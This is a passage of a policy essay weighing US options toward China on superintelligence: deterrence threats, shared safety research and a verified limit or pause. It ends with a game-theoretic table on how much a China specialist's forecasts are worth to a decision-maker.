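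Hendrycks and Khoja answer that much of this danger comes from superintelligence itself. Countries would be tempted to attack one another's projects even without the proposal, so it is better to agree on warnings and stages. They also think deterrence could lead to inspections, because a government worried about sabotage has a reason to show that its data centres are harmless. And a threat can work without an exact threshold. No rival has tested, for example, how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be before the United States answered with nuclear weapons.

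That argument is a fair defence of talking about red lines, but a weaker defence of making threats now. If China is racing and its leaders believe in superintelligence, a threat might deter them, at some risk of war. If China is putting AI in factories instead, it is not bidding for dominance, and an American threat to bomb its data centres would look like a threat to its economy. The chance of attacking the wrong target is highest if nobody can tell which is true. Quiet preparation is harder to rule out, because Hendrycks and Khoja note that spies and military hackers already prepare against rivals when much less is at stake.

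### Shared safety research

No government gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to help the other avoid it. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States helped its enemy because a stolen or misused Soviet weapon could have killed Americans.

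The United States can publish its AI safety methods without knowing whether China is racing or spreading AI through its economy, and without waiting for a treaty. If China is racing, publishing is especially valuable, because Chinese developers will be cutting corners and may adopt a safety method that is free. If China is spreading AI through its economy, it will have agents running in millions of offices and factories, and the same methods will make them less likely to misbehave.

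Not every discovery is suitable for sharing. A technique that makes AI follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better weapon, and a detailed account of how a model fails helps an attacker find its weaknesses. The benefit of sharing lies in the safety methods themselves. Sharing is a weaker signal of peaceful aims than Rendall and colleagues hope, because a government racing as fast as it could would have the same reason to share.

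### A verified limit or pause

The case for a unilateral American pause depends on China's intentions about as much as the case for a crash programme does. A pause could give China the lead if it is racing, but China might slow down too if it is content to follow. The case for a verified limit depends much less on China's intentions, because inspectors would report what China was doing whatever it wanted.

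Katzke and Futerman think such a limit is more practical than it sounds if it covers only projects to build superintelligence. They accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, but argue that a superintelligence project would stand out from ordinary AI and that no economy would depend on it yet. A government could protect its secrets by keeping its largest training centres separate from the computers its army uses. They acknowledge that this becomes harder if developers learn to spread training over many small sites.

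If China mainly wants economic growth, its government would give up little by accepting a narrow limit of this kind, though Alibaba and DeepSeek might object. The limit would also be less urgent, since only American companies would be close to it. If China is racing, the limit is far more important and far harder to get. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a mutual deal. The threat could work on a government that wants to win, provided Washington would really lift it in return for a deal, but it might convince a less ambitious government that the Americans meant to hold it back all along.

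Neither government wants to slow down at the moment. Lee (2026) writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the September summit produced no agreement to slow anything, and that Trump said afterwards he still intended to outpace China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for enforcement and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

The United States can develop the means of inspection now. Delaney lists this, along with more alignment research, among the steps worth taking whether one favours racing or mutual deterrence. If the official later learns that China is racing, the tools for a limit will exist, and if China never races, the government will have wasted a fairly small research budget. Even a successful limit may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available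 hardware, so a limit would mostly give safety research more time.

### What a specialist's advice is worth

The official can decide in favour of better security or safety research without consulting a specialist on China, but a specialist's advice could change the decision on a crash programme or broad chip controls. The table compares the earlier assurance game, assuming an even chance of Chinese restraint, to the prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone has a payoff of 5.

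| Advice about China's choice | Average payoff, assurance game | Average payoff, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Right 60 percent of the time | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Right 80 percent of the time | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Always right | 3 | 3.5 |

When the specialist who is right 80 percent of the time predicts restraint, the official should hold back, for an expected payoff of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. When that specialist predicts a race, the official should race, for an expected payoff of 2.2. The two predictions are equally likely, so the average is 2.7. When the specialist who is right 60 percent of the time predicts restraint, racing is still slightly better, with an expected payoff of 2.6 against 2.4 for holding back.

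Advice helps most when the official is close to undecided. If the official put the chance of Chinese restraint at 90 percent, holding back would be worth 3.6, and perfect advice would raise that only to 3.8. At two-thirds, where racing and holding back are equally good, perfect advice would add about 0.67. Advice must also be more accurate to be useful when holding back alone would do more harm. If holding back alone were worth −20, the specialist who is right 80 percent of the time would be no use, because the official would race even after a prediction of restraint.

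These figures leave out an effect that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on, which is that American restraint could itself make China less likely to race. Suppose the chance of Chinese restraint is 50 percent if the United States races and 70 percent if Beijing can see the United States holding back. Holding back is then worth 2.8 and racing 2.5, so the official should hold back without any forecast. The same is true if the second chance is anything above 62.5 percent. To find out whether it is, the official would have to ask the specialist how Beijing would respond to American restraint, which is a harder question than what Beijing wants today.
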